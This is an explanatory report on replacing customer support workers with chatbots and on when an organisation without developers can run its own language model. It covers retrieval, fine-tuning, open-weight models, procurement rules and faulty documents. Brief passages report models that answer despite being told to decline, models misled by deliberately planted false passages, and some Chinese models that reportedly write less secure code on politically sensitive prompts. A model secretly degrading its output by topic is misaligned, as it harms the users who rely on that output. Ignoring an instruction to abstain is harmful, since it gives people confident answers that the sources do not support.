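# Replacing customer support staff with chatbots: when an in-house language model is feasible for a non-technical organisation

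## Customer support work and how chatbots answer it

Customer support workers help people who already deal with an organisation and want something from it, such as information, an account change, a refund or sometimes an apology. They answer by telephone, email and chat. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Occupations with the largest job declines*, counted about 2.67 million of these workers in 2025 and projected 5.3% fewer by 2035. A chatbot is software that answers customers in text or speech. Older chatbots matched a customer's words to a stock reply. Newer ones use a language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text how to continue any text it receives, so they can write replies to questions nobody anticipated.

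Vendors now offer such chatbots as a substitute for support workers to organisations with no software team. Some of those organisations would like to run the language model partly or wholly themselves (an in-house model) instead of paying a supplier for each use.

Support chatbots have improved since 2023, so experience with the older ones is a poor guide to whether chatbots can replace support staff now. As of December 2026, more than a billion people use AI, and the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five AI agents, meaning chatbots that can also act in company systems, at the bank Nubank. On a measure of customer satisfaction, four of the five scored within roughly 1 to 10 points of expert support workers. For the agent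 that handled overdue debts, the gap was 23.6 points. The comparison may overstate the agents' performance because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, passing hard cases to workers raises the score on the cases that remain.

### What support workers do

O*NET OnLine, the US government's database of occupations, lists customer support tasks including providing information about products, preparing change-of-address records, refunding money, adjusting bills and referring unresolved grievances to another department. Of the workers who responded to its survey, 42% said they deal with unpleasant or angry people every day.

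To judge a chatbot, it helps to sort requests by what is needed to answer them. A request for information ("how do I report a broken window?") needs little more than the right document. An account change, such as a new phone number or a different payment date, needs proof of identity and access to a company system. A tenant who wants a late fee waived, or a repair moved up the queue, is asking for something the written rules rule out or leave open, so the request needs someone with the authority to make an exception. Complaints and distress need judgement about the person. *Getting you the right help when you need it*, from the housing provider ForHousing, describes a tenant who was struggling with essential living costs. A support worker listened, worked out what was going on and arranged emergency help with local partners.

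Real conversations often shift from one type to another. Berneslai Homes' *Contact Centre Performance*, a summary from a landlord in Barnsley, England, gives separate satisfaction scores for reporting a new repair, chasing up a repair, rent enquiries and lettings enquiries. A tenant chasing a repair may seem to want only information, such as when the plumber is coming, but may have asked twice already and really want an earlier slot or somebody to take a complaint. An experienced support worker will usually notice this quickly. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*, people typically enter the occupation with a high school diploma and train on the job, which suggests that they learn a fair amount from colleagues that isn't written in any manual.

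### Organisations without a software team

For running a chatbot, an organisation is non-technical if it lacks developers to write and change software, engineers on call to repair it at night, and people who can test whether a change to a language model made its answers better or worse. Size and sector do not determine whether an organisation has these people. A hospital with four thousand staff may have none of them, while a software firm of six may have them all.

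A hypothetical housing association is used here as an example of a non-technical organisation. It has 5,000 support conversations a month, eight support workers, no developers, and one IT generalist who looks after the laptops, accounts and phones. Each support worker handles an average of 625 conversations a month, or about 30 every working day.

Those figures are small compared with those of real landlords. Berneslai Homes handled 143,529 calls in the year to March 2026, about 12,000 a month. ForHousing answered 167,484 calls and 46,072 emails in a year, and held 3,608 webchats. Webchat made up less than 2% of ForHousing's contacts across these three channels, so a text chatbot on its website would reach very few of its tenants unless it also handled emails or phone calls, or more tenants started using webchat.

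### One message through a chatbot

Suppose a tenant of the example organisation writes on Monday morning that the boiler has been out since Friday and there is a baby in the flat, and asks when someone is coming.

Ordinary software assembles the language model's input. This input contains standing instructions (on tone, limits and what never to promise), the conversation so far, and descriptions of the company systems the chatbot may use. At Nubank, it also contains routines, which are the company's existing procedures for human staff rewritten as ordered steps, and a scratchpad of what the customer has supplied, so that the chatbot does not ask for it again.

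In the next step, retrieval, software searches the knowledge base, meaning the organisation's written policies, procedures and help articles, for passages relevant to the message and adds the best few to the model's input. The customer-service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) searches by matching both words and meaning, then merges and re-ranks the results. Matching by meaning matters here because the tenant wrote about a boiler, while the relevant policy may be headed "loss of heating or hot water".

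The model then writes its answer in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word; a reply of 90 words takes about 120 of them. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one, and the slightly longer text goes back in for the following step. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) has the formula:

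$$P(A \mid Q, C) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(a_k \mid a_1, \dots, a_{k-1};\, C;\, Q)$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $C$ the retrieved text, and $A$ the answer, with tokens $a_1$ to $a_n$. The probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the question, the retrieved text and the tokens before it. The retrieved text only shifts these probabilities, though often strongly, and no term in the formula checks the answer against it.

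In the boiler case, the policy gives the standard response time for a heating failure, but this tenant's appointment is in the repairs system. To find it, the model writes a structured request that names a tool (a function that developers have connected to the chatbot) and the details to look up. Ordinary software runs the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its reply. This process is called tool use. Nubank's card-delivery agent has separate tools for fetching the customer's profile, checking where the card is and issuing a replacement. Gupta and colleagues say a support chatbot usually has 5 to 15 tools. Issuing a card changes records, unlike a look-up, and a model may call the same tool again after a glitch. They therefore insist that every action be safe to repeat, so that a customer isn't sent two cards. The example organisation would also need someone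 to connect the chatbot to the repairs system, and none of its staff can do this.

A conversation ends when it is closed or escalated, meaning transferred to a support worker, preferably with the full record so that the tenant need not start again. Nubank's agents escalate when a request falls outside their routines, when they cannot get the necessary data, or when confidence in the proposed reply is low. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, also takes the customer's mood into account. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which monitoring software flags chats where the customer expresses frustration or the AI agent is stuck. A supervising worker can also step in unprompted.

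In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, plain program code rather than the model enforces the limit on clarifying questions and the conditions for a handover. This seems safer, since a limit of, say, two clarifying questions then holds whatever the model writes.

If the tenant receives a date for the plumber's visit and leaves the chat, the conversation closes whether or not the plumber turns up. The number of closed conversations is therefore a bad measure of how many problems were solved.

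### Why a fluent answer can lack support

Now suppose the repairs system returned nothing and the policy gave no response time for heating. The chatbot should say that it does not have the answer, but it may instead promise the tenant that an engineer will attend within 24 hours. Researchers call this a hallucination, meaning a plausible statement that is false or that the documents do not support. Hallucinations are hard to spot because, as *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out, answers about a document are usually fluent and mostly correct, and nothing in the writing marks out a date or figure that the document lacks.

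Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace false answers partly to how models learn. Models learn patterns, and an arbitrary fact that appears only once in the training text has no pattern to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the researchers expect a model that has completed only this first stage of training to give false answers on at least a fifth of birthdays.

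Later training should correct this but does not fully do so, and Kalai and colleagues blame the marking scheme. Most tests developers use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. If a wrong answer instead loses $t/(1-t)$ points, the average becomes $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t)$, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. With $t = 0.8$, a wrong answer loses four points, and a model does better to abstain unless it is more than 80% likely to be right. For a landlord that promises repairs to tenants, something like the second scheme is surely closer to the real consequences of a wrong answer.

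Retrieval greatly reduces wrong answers. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) asked three commercial retrieval products and a model without documents 1,000 factual questions, three times each. Wrong answers fell from about 56% without documents to 2–3% with them. But the documents turned out not to contain the answers to 18 of the questions, and the three products still answered these in 16.7%, 22.2% and 98.1% of trials.

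The test used only 18 questions, and Do Rosario and colleagues have a stake in the result because their company makes the product that scored 16.7%. Still, the 98.1% result is hard to dismiss, because the product with that score had been explicitly instructed to decline when the documents held no answer. It answered 53 times anyway, and 33 of those answers happened to be correct because the questions concerned public facts in the model's training data. That data is unlikely to include a particular housing association's repair times. It will include many other landlords' repair times, which is arguably worse than including none, because the model could give those instead.

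A misleading document can do more damage than a missing one. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), small models instructed to abstain answered at most 3% of the time when the retrieved text lacked the answer. When the text included a fluent passage that supported a wrong answer, they answered between 13.6% and 74.3% of the time, depending on the model and question set, and only 3% of those answers were correct. The researchers planted the false passages deliberately, but an organisation can create the same problem by accident if it keeps last year's repairs policy in the same folder as this year's.

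### Replacement, first contact and drafting

"Using AI in customer support" can mean quite different arrangements, and people often apply the claims made for one to another.

A chatbot replaces support workers when it handles whole conversations, with no worker checking its replies before customers see them, and the organisation cuts posts or leaves vacancies unfilled as a result. Replacing every worker would leave nobody to take escalated conversations, so in practice "replacement" usually means employing fewer support workers.

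A first-contact chatbot opens every conversation, and support workers take over the ones it can't resolve. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in early 2024. The chatbot pulled up the customer's order history and suggested solutions from a fixed list. If that failed, the customer could move to a support worker in the same chat window. Such a chatbot may save a lot of work or hardly any, depending on what customers ask.

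A drafting chatbot never addresses the customer. Ni and colleagues studied one on the same site, which showed the support worker a suggested diagnosis and solution. The worker could send the text with one click, edit it or ignore it, and workers with access used a suggestion in about 22% of chats. A worker who reads a draft might catch an invented date before it reaches the tenant, but nobody checks the text first when a chatbot answers alone.

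These categories can overlap. Later in 2024, Alibaba let an AI agent conduct whole conversations on Taobao while a worker supervised and could take over. Wang and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of chats were standard enough to qualify. Alibaba therefore ran a first-contact chatbot, a drafting tool and a supervised AI agent within one year, and a headline about its "customer service AI" could have referred to any of them.

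Surveys of managers suggest that organisations still use AI to assist support staff more often than to replace them. Of the 321 service leaders in Gartner's *Survey Finds Only 20% of Customer Service Leaders Report AI-Driven Headcount Reduction* (2025), 55% reported stable staffing while handling more customers. In a newer Gartner survey of 275 leaders, reported in Gibson's *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (2026), 21% had cut support staff because of AI, by an average of 16.7%. A cut of that size would remove about one and a third of the example organisation's eight posts.

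## What counts as an in-house language model

People who ask for an "in-house" chatbot may want a model that nobody else has, a computer in their own building, or just an assurance that customers' messages won't end up on an unfamiliar company's servers. These options differ enormously in cost and in the skills they require. An organisation that only wants to protect its messages can waste a lot of money on a model or machine it doesn't need.

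### The model, the machine and the data

A language model is a set of files containing billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. If the developer lets anyone download those files, the model is called open-weight. Answering the tenant with the broken boiler requires the files, a machine to run them on, and a way to get the tenant's message to that machine. Each can come from a different company.

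According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the short-term rental company Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One of these models powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that the servers belong to a US-based service provider. Airbnb therefore neither built the original model nor owns the machines. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, says in Bloomberg's *Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that no Chinese company has access to Airbnb's data. Two committees of the US House of Representatives object to Airbnb's choice of model but accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces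 the risk of user data going directly to China.

Owning the computer that runs the model doesn't guarantee that the data stays in the building. If an organisation's helpdesk software runs on a supplier's servers, a tenant's message is on those servers before the model processes it, and running the model in-house doesn't remove that copy.

An organisation can often get enough control over its data by contract. An API, meaning paid access to a model on the supplier's computers, comes with terms on how long the supplier keeps messages, whether it may train on them and sometimes in which country it processes them. Contractual control is weaker than physical control because the organisation has to trust the supplier to comply, but a landlord that keeps its email and tenancy records with outside suppliers already relies on that kind of trust. Physical control is worth the trouble mainly where a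 law, funder or client forbids outside processing.

### Five degrees of ownership

In practice, a language model is in-house if the organisation's own staff install it, update it and restart it when it stops, even if it runs on a rented machine. It can be a model the organisation trained from scratch, an open-weight model it fine-tuned (trained further on its own examples) or an open-weight model it runs unchanged. A model used through an API or as part of a finished support product is not in-house, because someone else runs it.

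| Arrangement | What the organisation controls | What its staff must know how to do | Where a customer's message goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Everything, including the text the model learns from | Research in machine learning, collecting text on a huge scale, running hundreds of processors at once | The organisation's own or rented machines |
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | The adapted weights and the timing of every update, but not the original training | Choosing examples, training, checking that the result beats the original, and running a model | The organisation's own or rented machines; some past messages also become training examples |
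| Running an open-weight model unchanged | The choice of model, the timing of updates, the instructions and the documents | Setting up and securing a server, keeping it going, writing the software around the model, testing answers | The organisation's own or rented machines |
| Building on an API | The instructions, the documents and the connections to company systems | Writing and maintaining the software around the model, testing answers | The API supplier's computers |
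| Buying a finished support product | The knowledge base and whatever settings the vendor offers | Writing clear procedures, reviewing conversations, managing a supplier | The vendor's computers, and often those of the company that supplies the vendor's model |

The skills required don't fall steadily down the table, because an organisation using an API still needs someone to write all the software around the model, from document search to escalation. Running a model in-house involves the same work, plus running a server. Of the five arrangements, the example organisation has the staff only for the finished product, and it would still need the vendor to connect the repairs system.

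An in-house model stays the same until the organisation replaces it, an advantage that no contract quite matches. API suppliers retire old models, and an organisation that has tested its chatbot carefully must then test it again on the replacement. An organisation can keep using a model it has downloaded even if the developer later changes the terms for newer versions, but that model will not improve.

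Some arrangements fall between the rows. Several API suppliers will fine-tune a model on their own computers, but the customer can't take the adapted weights elsewhere. Hosting companies sell API access to open-weight models, so the customer still sends its messages to an outside company but can move to another host, or to its own server, without changing the model. A contractor can also install and maintain an open-weight model on the organisation's own machine. This may be the most realistic option for an organisation that must keep its data on its own premises but has no engineers, though it depends on the contractor responding when the machine fails.

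### Training a model from scratch

Researchers estimate the computation needed to train a language model with a simple rule:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from using about two operations per parameter for each token to predict the next token, and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

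For a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the rule gives $6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Developers train models on GPUs, processors that carry out many multiplications at once. A single data-centre GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would need $1.8 \times 10^9$ seconds, which is 500,000 hours or 57 years. A thousand of them would take about three weeks. At $2 per GPU-hour, the training would cost about $1 million.

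The estimate covers one training run in which nothing goes wrong. Meta reports that training Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model of the same size trained on about the same amount of text, took 1.3 million GPU-hours, or 2.6 times the estimate. Neither number includes abandoned runs, collecting and cleaning the text, or the researchers' salaries.

A rich organisation could find the money, but getting enough text is harder. The example housing association has 600,000 conversations from ten years. At 500 tokens each, they contain 300 million tokens, or 0.002% of 15 trillion. A model trained only on those conversations would not have enough text to learn English well, let alone plumbing. The association would therefore have to collect the same public text that every other developer uses, and after that expense it would probably have a worse model than one it could have downloaded for free.

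Bloomberg, the financial data company, had a much better case for training its own model. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, Irsoy et al., 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters, trained for about 53 days on 512 GPUs. Bloomberg's archive of financial documents supplied 363 billion tokens, about 1,200 times as many as the example organisation's tickets, and the team added a similar amount of general text. The model beat open models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan et al., 2023) compared it with GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time. Even without Bloomberg's archive, GPT-4 did better on several of the financial tests, though not all.

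Companies with far more engineers than a housing association now often build on models that others have trained. Airbnb did so with Qwen, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These are only two companies, but if Anysphere, which sells AI, saw no need to train a model from scratch, a landlord surely has no need to either.

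Some organisations outside the big AI companies still train models from scratch, mostly for public rather than commercial purposes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. An organisation whose customers speak a language that existing models handle badly might have a reason to join such a project, but it would be unwise to attempt one alone.

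### Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning takes a model that already writes fluently and adjusts it with thousands of examples, such as past questions paired with good replies. It can change every parameter, but this needs a lot of memory because the usual training method stores an adjustment and some running averages alongside each parameter, about 16 bytes in total. For 8 billion parameters, that is about 128 gigabytes, plus memory for the training examples.

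Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced a much cheaper method in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. A matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes a list of 4,096 numbers and turns it into another list of the same length. It holds $4096 \times 4096 = 16{,}777{,}216$ parameters. LoRA leaves all of them as they are and trains a correction, which it builds from two thin matrices:

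$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying them gives a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, so the correction can change every number in $W$. But training only has to find the numbers in $A$ and $B$. There are $2 \times 4096 \times 16 = 131{,}072$ of these, which is 1/128 of the 16.8 million in $W$.

The number 16 is the rank of the correction. It limits how complicated the correction can be, because whatever the input, the correction can only add a mixture of 16 fixed patterns to the output. LoRA works if the new behaviour is simple compared with what the model already knows. It can teach the model to reply in two short paragraphs and sign off with the landlord's name, but not to write in Welsh.

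Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, and the organisation adapts two matrices of this size in each. It trains 8.4 million numbers, about a tenth of one percent of the model. At two bytes per number, the adapter is a 17-megabyte file, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model itself. Training still has to hold the whole model in memory, but it needs the 16 bytes per number only for the adapter, so one good GPU is enough. After training, the organisation can add $BA$ into $W$ permanently, and the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

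Computation is therefore no longer much of a barrier to fine-tuning. The difficult parts are getting good examples and judging whether the fine-tuned model is an improvement, and LoRA doesn't help with either.

Whether fine-tuning is suitable also depends on what the organisation wants the model to learn. It suits tasks that repeat the same form many thousands of times. Airbnb has a fine-tuned Qwen model that summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Fine-tuning is much less suitable for teaching facts, partly because models learn one-off facts poorly, as Kalai and colleagues argue, and partly because facts change. When the landlord shortens its response time for heating failures, a worker can correct the policy document in a minute, and a chatbot that uses retrieval will use the new version from then on. A model trained on ten years of tickets may still give the old response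 time because it appeared so often in the training data.

An adapter also works only with the model it was trained with. To switch to a better open-weight model, the organisation has to train and test again. Good open-weight models have recently appeared every few months, so an organisation without developers could easily find that its adapted model is worse than a newer, unmodified one. It makes sense to try an unmodified model with good documents first and fine-tune only if a specific fault remains.

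### How good open-weight models are

An in-house model is only worth considering if the models available for download, called open-weight models, are good enough. The best of them are now close to the best closed models, which customers can use only through a supplier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

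On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that level 93 days earlier. This gap was only 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, and it grows each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The top closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. As Raschka points out, the laboratories may also have had stronger models in private for some time.

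Other measurements mostly give a similar or somewhat longer delay. The research group Epoch AI found an average delay of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 tests and found a delay of roughly 4 to 6 months where the questions were public, but 8 to 10 months where they were private. One likely explanation is that public questions end up in training text, which raises the scores of models trained on it. A landlord's own questions are private, so the delay it experiences may be closer to the longer figure.

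Even ten months is not long for this kind of work. Alibaba ran the experiments with first-contact and drafting chatbots in 2024, and today's open-weight models are far stronger than any model available then. For questions about rent dates and broken windows, the remaining gap probably matters less than the quality of the documents.

Size is a more serious problem, because the open-weight models that score three or six months behind are very large. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, Peng, Lin and Lee (2026) ran GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, which was the top open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index in mid-2026. It has 753 billion parameters, though it uses only 40 billion for any one token. Even after compression to about four bits per parameter, the files take up around 465 gigabytes, and the team needed four data-centre GPUs to run the model.

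Smaller models can run on much smaller machines. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) found that models with about 30 billion parameters could run on a single consumer GPU. One of these, EXAONE 4.0 32B, scored 81.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 87.1% for GPT-5, a leading closed model in 2025. The paper lists customer support among the tasks for which such models are accurate enough. That may well be true, and small models have had another year to improve, but the claim is based on tests of mathematics, science and programming, none of which included support conversations.

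There is some evidence that a small gap in test scores can hide a larger gap at work. Peng and colleagues followed one developer who wrote software with Claude Opus through an API for 28 days, then with GLM on the company's own machines for another 28. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, against 56 for Claude Opus, yet 74.9% of the changes made in the GLM period were repairs to faulty code, compared with 45.9% in the Claude period. The model may account for only part of that difference, because the study covered a single developer and the programs that connected each model to the code also differed. The work was also programming, where early mistakes pile up over dozens of steps. In customer support, a weaker model is more likely to go wrong when an AI agent has to check a tenancy, find a slot and rebook a plumber than when it answers a question about office hours, which takes one step.

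Kimi's ranking is very little help in predicting how well a model one-thirtieth of its size will perform. An organisation considering an open-weight model should therefore test the exact model it can afford to run, with the same compression it would use in practice, on its own past conversations.

### Where the models come from

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year at the leading site for open models, according to a US congressional report that Bot Mutiny summarises. In the ranking the report used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Ergo, which Amazon released eleven days after the report, improved the American position but did not close the gap.

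The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) published the report as a warning on 20 November. They compare Chinese models to Huawei network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. They consider models even harder to deal with, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. They also warn that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

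Data going to China is a weak objection to a support chatbot whose model runs on the organisation's own server, as the committees largely accept. How hard the model is to remove depends on how the organisation has built the chatbot. The delivery company DoorDash told investigators that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. A model is easy to replace if it is unmodified and sits behind a simple connection, but fine-tuning makes replacement slower.

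Hidden behaviour is harder to assess. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees warned that Chinese models censor and manipulate information. This will seldom affect a conversation about a boiler. Their later report also cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A fault of that sort would be more worrying in an AI agent with access to tenants' records. Nobody can tell whether a model has such faults by reading its weights, which are billions of numbers. The training data would help, but Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full recipe for its data. This limited openness is a problem with open-weight models from any country.

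A model's country of origin could determine whether an organisation may use it for US federal contract work. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a ban on Chinese-developed models in such work among the chairmen's 12 recommendations. According to Bot Mutiny, there would be a narrow process for waivers. The recommendation has no legal force yet, but if Congress or the administration adopted it, a nonprofit that answers a helpline under a federal contract could not use Qwen or Kimi for that work without a waiver, even on a machine in its own office with no connection to China.

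Some restrictions already exist. *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies* (Chen, 2026) reports on an order against the products of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. According to the official notice quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order also covers third-party products developed using DeepSeek's technology. It applies to the agencies, but a contractor that supplies them with a chatbot built on DeepSeek would lose the sale.

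Rules for US federal contractors could go further. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, drafted a clause banning "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities" from work under its contracts, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. Read literally, the ban would have excluded France's Mistral and South Korea's EXAONE along with every Chinese model. The agency substantially revised the clause in June. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that the new version applies where a language model processes government data, and that its duties extend to every company in the model's supply chain. The clause was still a proposal in July, and contractors had until 3 August to comment, according to Robles (2026)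 in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*. A contractor choosing a model should check the current text of the clause, and an American model is the safer choice until the rules are final.

The same issue can arise with a finished product, because the vendor may have built it on an open-weight model without saying so. Cursor's users only learned that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model after an independent developer identified it. An organisation that does federal work should have a contract that names the underlying model and requires the vendor to give notice before changing it.

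## The information a support chatbot needs

A downloaded model can write a polite reply about a broken boiler, but it contains nothing about a particular landlord's repair times or a tenant's appointment. The organisation has to supply four kinds of information: the knowledge base, past conversations, live account records, and the unwritten rules that experienced workers apply. An organisation with ten years of past conversations may still lack the information its chatbot needs most.

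### Four kinds of information

Suppose a tenant of the example organisation writes, "Can you take that fine off my account?" The tenant means the late fee.

The knowledge base contains the rule that the landlord charges a fee when rent arrives more than seven days late. It is the only one of the four kinds of information that managers have approved as the organisation's official position, so general answers should come from it.

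Only the account record can show, for example, that a tenant paid nine days late and that this was their first late payment in six years, because documents describe tenants in general and old conversations describe the account as it used to be. When a question comes in, the chatbot has to check who is asking and then look up the record.

Past conversations show that tenants tend to call the fee a "fine". They also show how often tenants ask about it and how workers word a refusal. A manager can use them to find out which questions the chatbot will face and which policies nobody has written. But they are a poor source of rules, because an old reply may have been wrong, made as an exception, or based on a policy that has since changed.

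The unwritten rule, which everyone on the team knows, is that workers always waive a first late fee. A chatbot with only the other three kinds of information would follow the policy and refuse the tenant, while any of the eight support workers would have agreed to waive the fee. Past conversations provide some evidence of the rule because they include many waived fees, but workers seldom write down the reason.

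### How retrieval finds a passage

Retrieval is the usual way to get written rules to the model. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls it the default for companies whose models must answer from documents that were not in the training data. A question and the policy that answers it may share few words. For example, the answer to "my boyfriend wants to move in, is that ok?" is in a policy headed "Changes to household composition", under which tenants need written consent before another adult takes up residence.

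Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. Software extracts each document's text, removes page numbers and repeated headers, and splits the rest into passages. If the example organisation's documents total 240,000 tokens, they would make 600 passages of 400 tokens each.

The simplest way to split a document is to cut it every 400 tokens, wherever that falls. The DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from Germany's data protection authorities, warns that such cuts can separate text that belongs together. Suppose the next paragraph of the household policy bars tenants in their first year from adding an adult. If that paragraph ends up in a different passage, the chatbot may find the rule without its exception and tell a new tenant to apply. Cutting at headings or letting neighbouring passages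 overlap by a few sentences makes this less likely.

A second, smaller model, the embedding model, then turns each passage into a list of numbers called a vector. It has learned from large amounts of text to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Software stores each vector with its passage in a database called the index.

When the tenant's question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and software compares that vector with each one in the index. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

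$$\text{similarity}(q, p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the question's vector and $p$ is the passage's. The top of the fraction multiplies each number in $q$ by the matching number in $p$ and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the result. If every vector has length 1, the bottom is 1 and can be ignored. One widely used OpenAI model produces vectors of 3,072 numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0).

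| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to household composition | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 |
| Lodgers and subletting | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 + 0 + 0 = 0.64 |
| Parking permits | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.36 |

The software ranks the passages and pastes the top five or so into the model's input, along with the question and an instruction to answer only from those passages. Five passages add about 2,000 tokens. If the household passage is among them, the model can say that the tenant needs written consent first and explain how to ask for it.

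Matching by meaning works less well on company documents than this example suggests. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) generated about 500,000 documents for an invented technology company, including misfiled and conflicting ones, and asked 500 questions about them. GPT-5.4 answered 68.8% of the questions correctly when keyword search supplied the documents and 51.4% when vector search did. Keyword search also did better on the 125 questions phrased to avoid the documents' wording, with 44.8% answered correctly compared with 32.8%. Sun and colleagues suspect that embedding models, which learn mostly from public text, have been trained on too little company jargon.

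A landlord's policies contain less jargon than a software company's chat messages, and both search methods did better in smaller collections, so search would probably work better for the example organisation. It should still use both methods. A worker can also make the household policy easier for either method to find, without an engineer's help, by adding the line "for example, your boyfriend, girlfriend or grown-up child wants to move in".

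### Faults in the documents

A similarity score measures whether a passage is about the same subject as the question, not whether it is true, current or complete. When the search returns the wrong passage, the model will "faithfully quote" it, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*. A better model can't fully make up for this. The documents themselves can cause wrong answers in at least three ways.

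A chatbot can give inconsistent answers when its source pages contradict each other. For example, a landlord's website might promise an engineer within 24 hours of a heating failure, while the tenant handbook promises one within 48. Both passages score highly as matches for a question about a broken boiler, so the chatbot may tell one tenant 24 hours and a neighbour 48. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) tested this problem with questions about medicines and research abstracts from different years, and found that contradictions between very similar abstracts made models' answers less accurate and less consistent. Contradictions can also lead to legal disputes. A passenger took Air Canada to a tribunal after its chatbot and website gave different rules on bereavement fares.

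Strong models can sometimes resolve contradictions between documents. Sun and colleagues included 20 questions on which documents conflicted, and GPT-5.4 with keyword search answered 18 of them correctly. But each of those questions had a known correct answer. The landlord may never have decided between 24 and 48 hours, in which case no model can find the right answer.

**Out-of-date pages can make a chatbot give wrong answers.** *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −1. Putting an old passage beside the current one cut scores by at least 20%, even though the models were given the current date and the date of each document and told to prefer the newest information. One model fell to −2.77%, which means it gave slightly more wrong answers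 than right ones. Models did worse with only an old passage than with no passage, because without one they usually said they didn't know.

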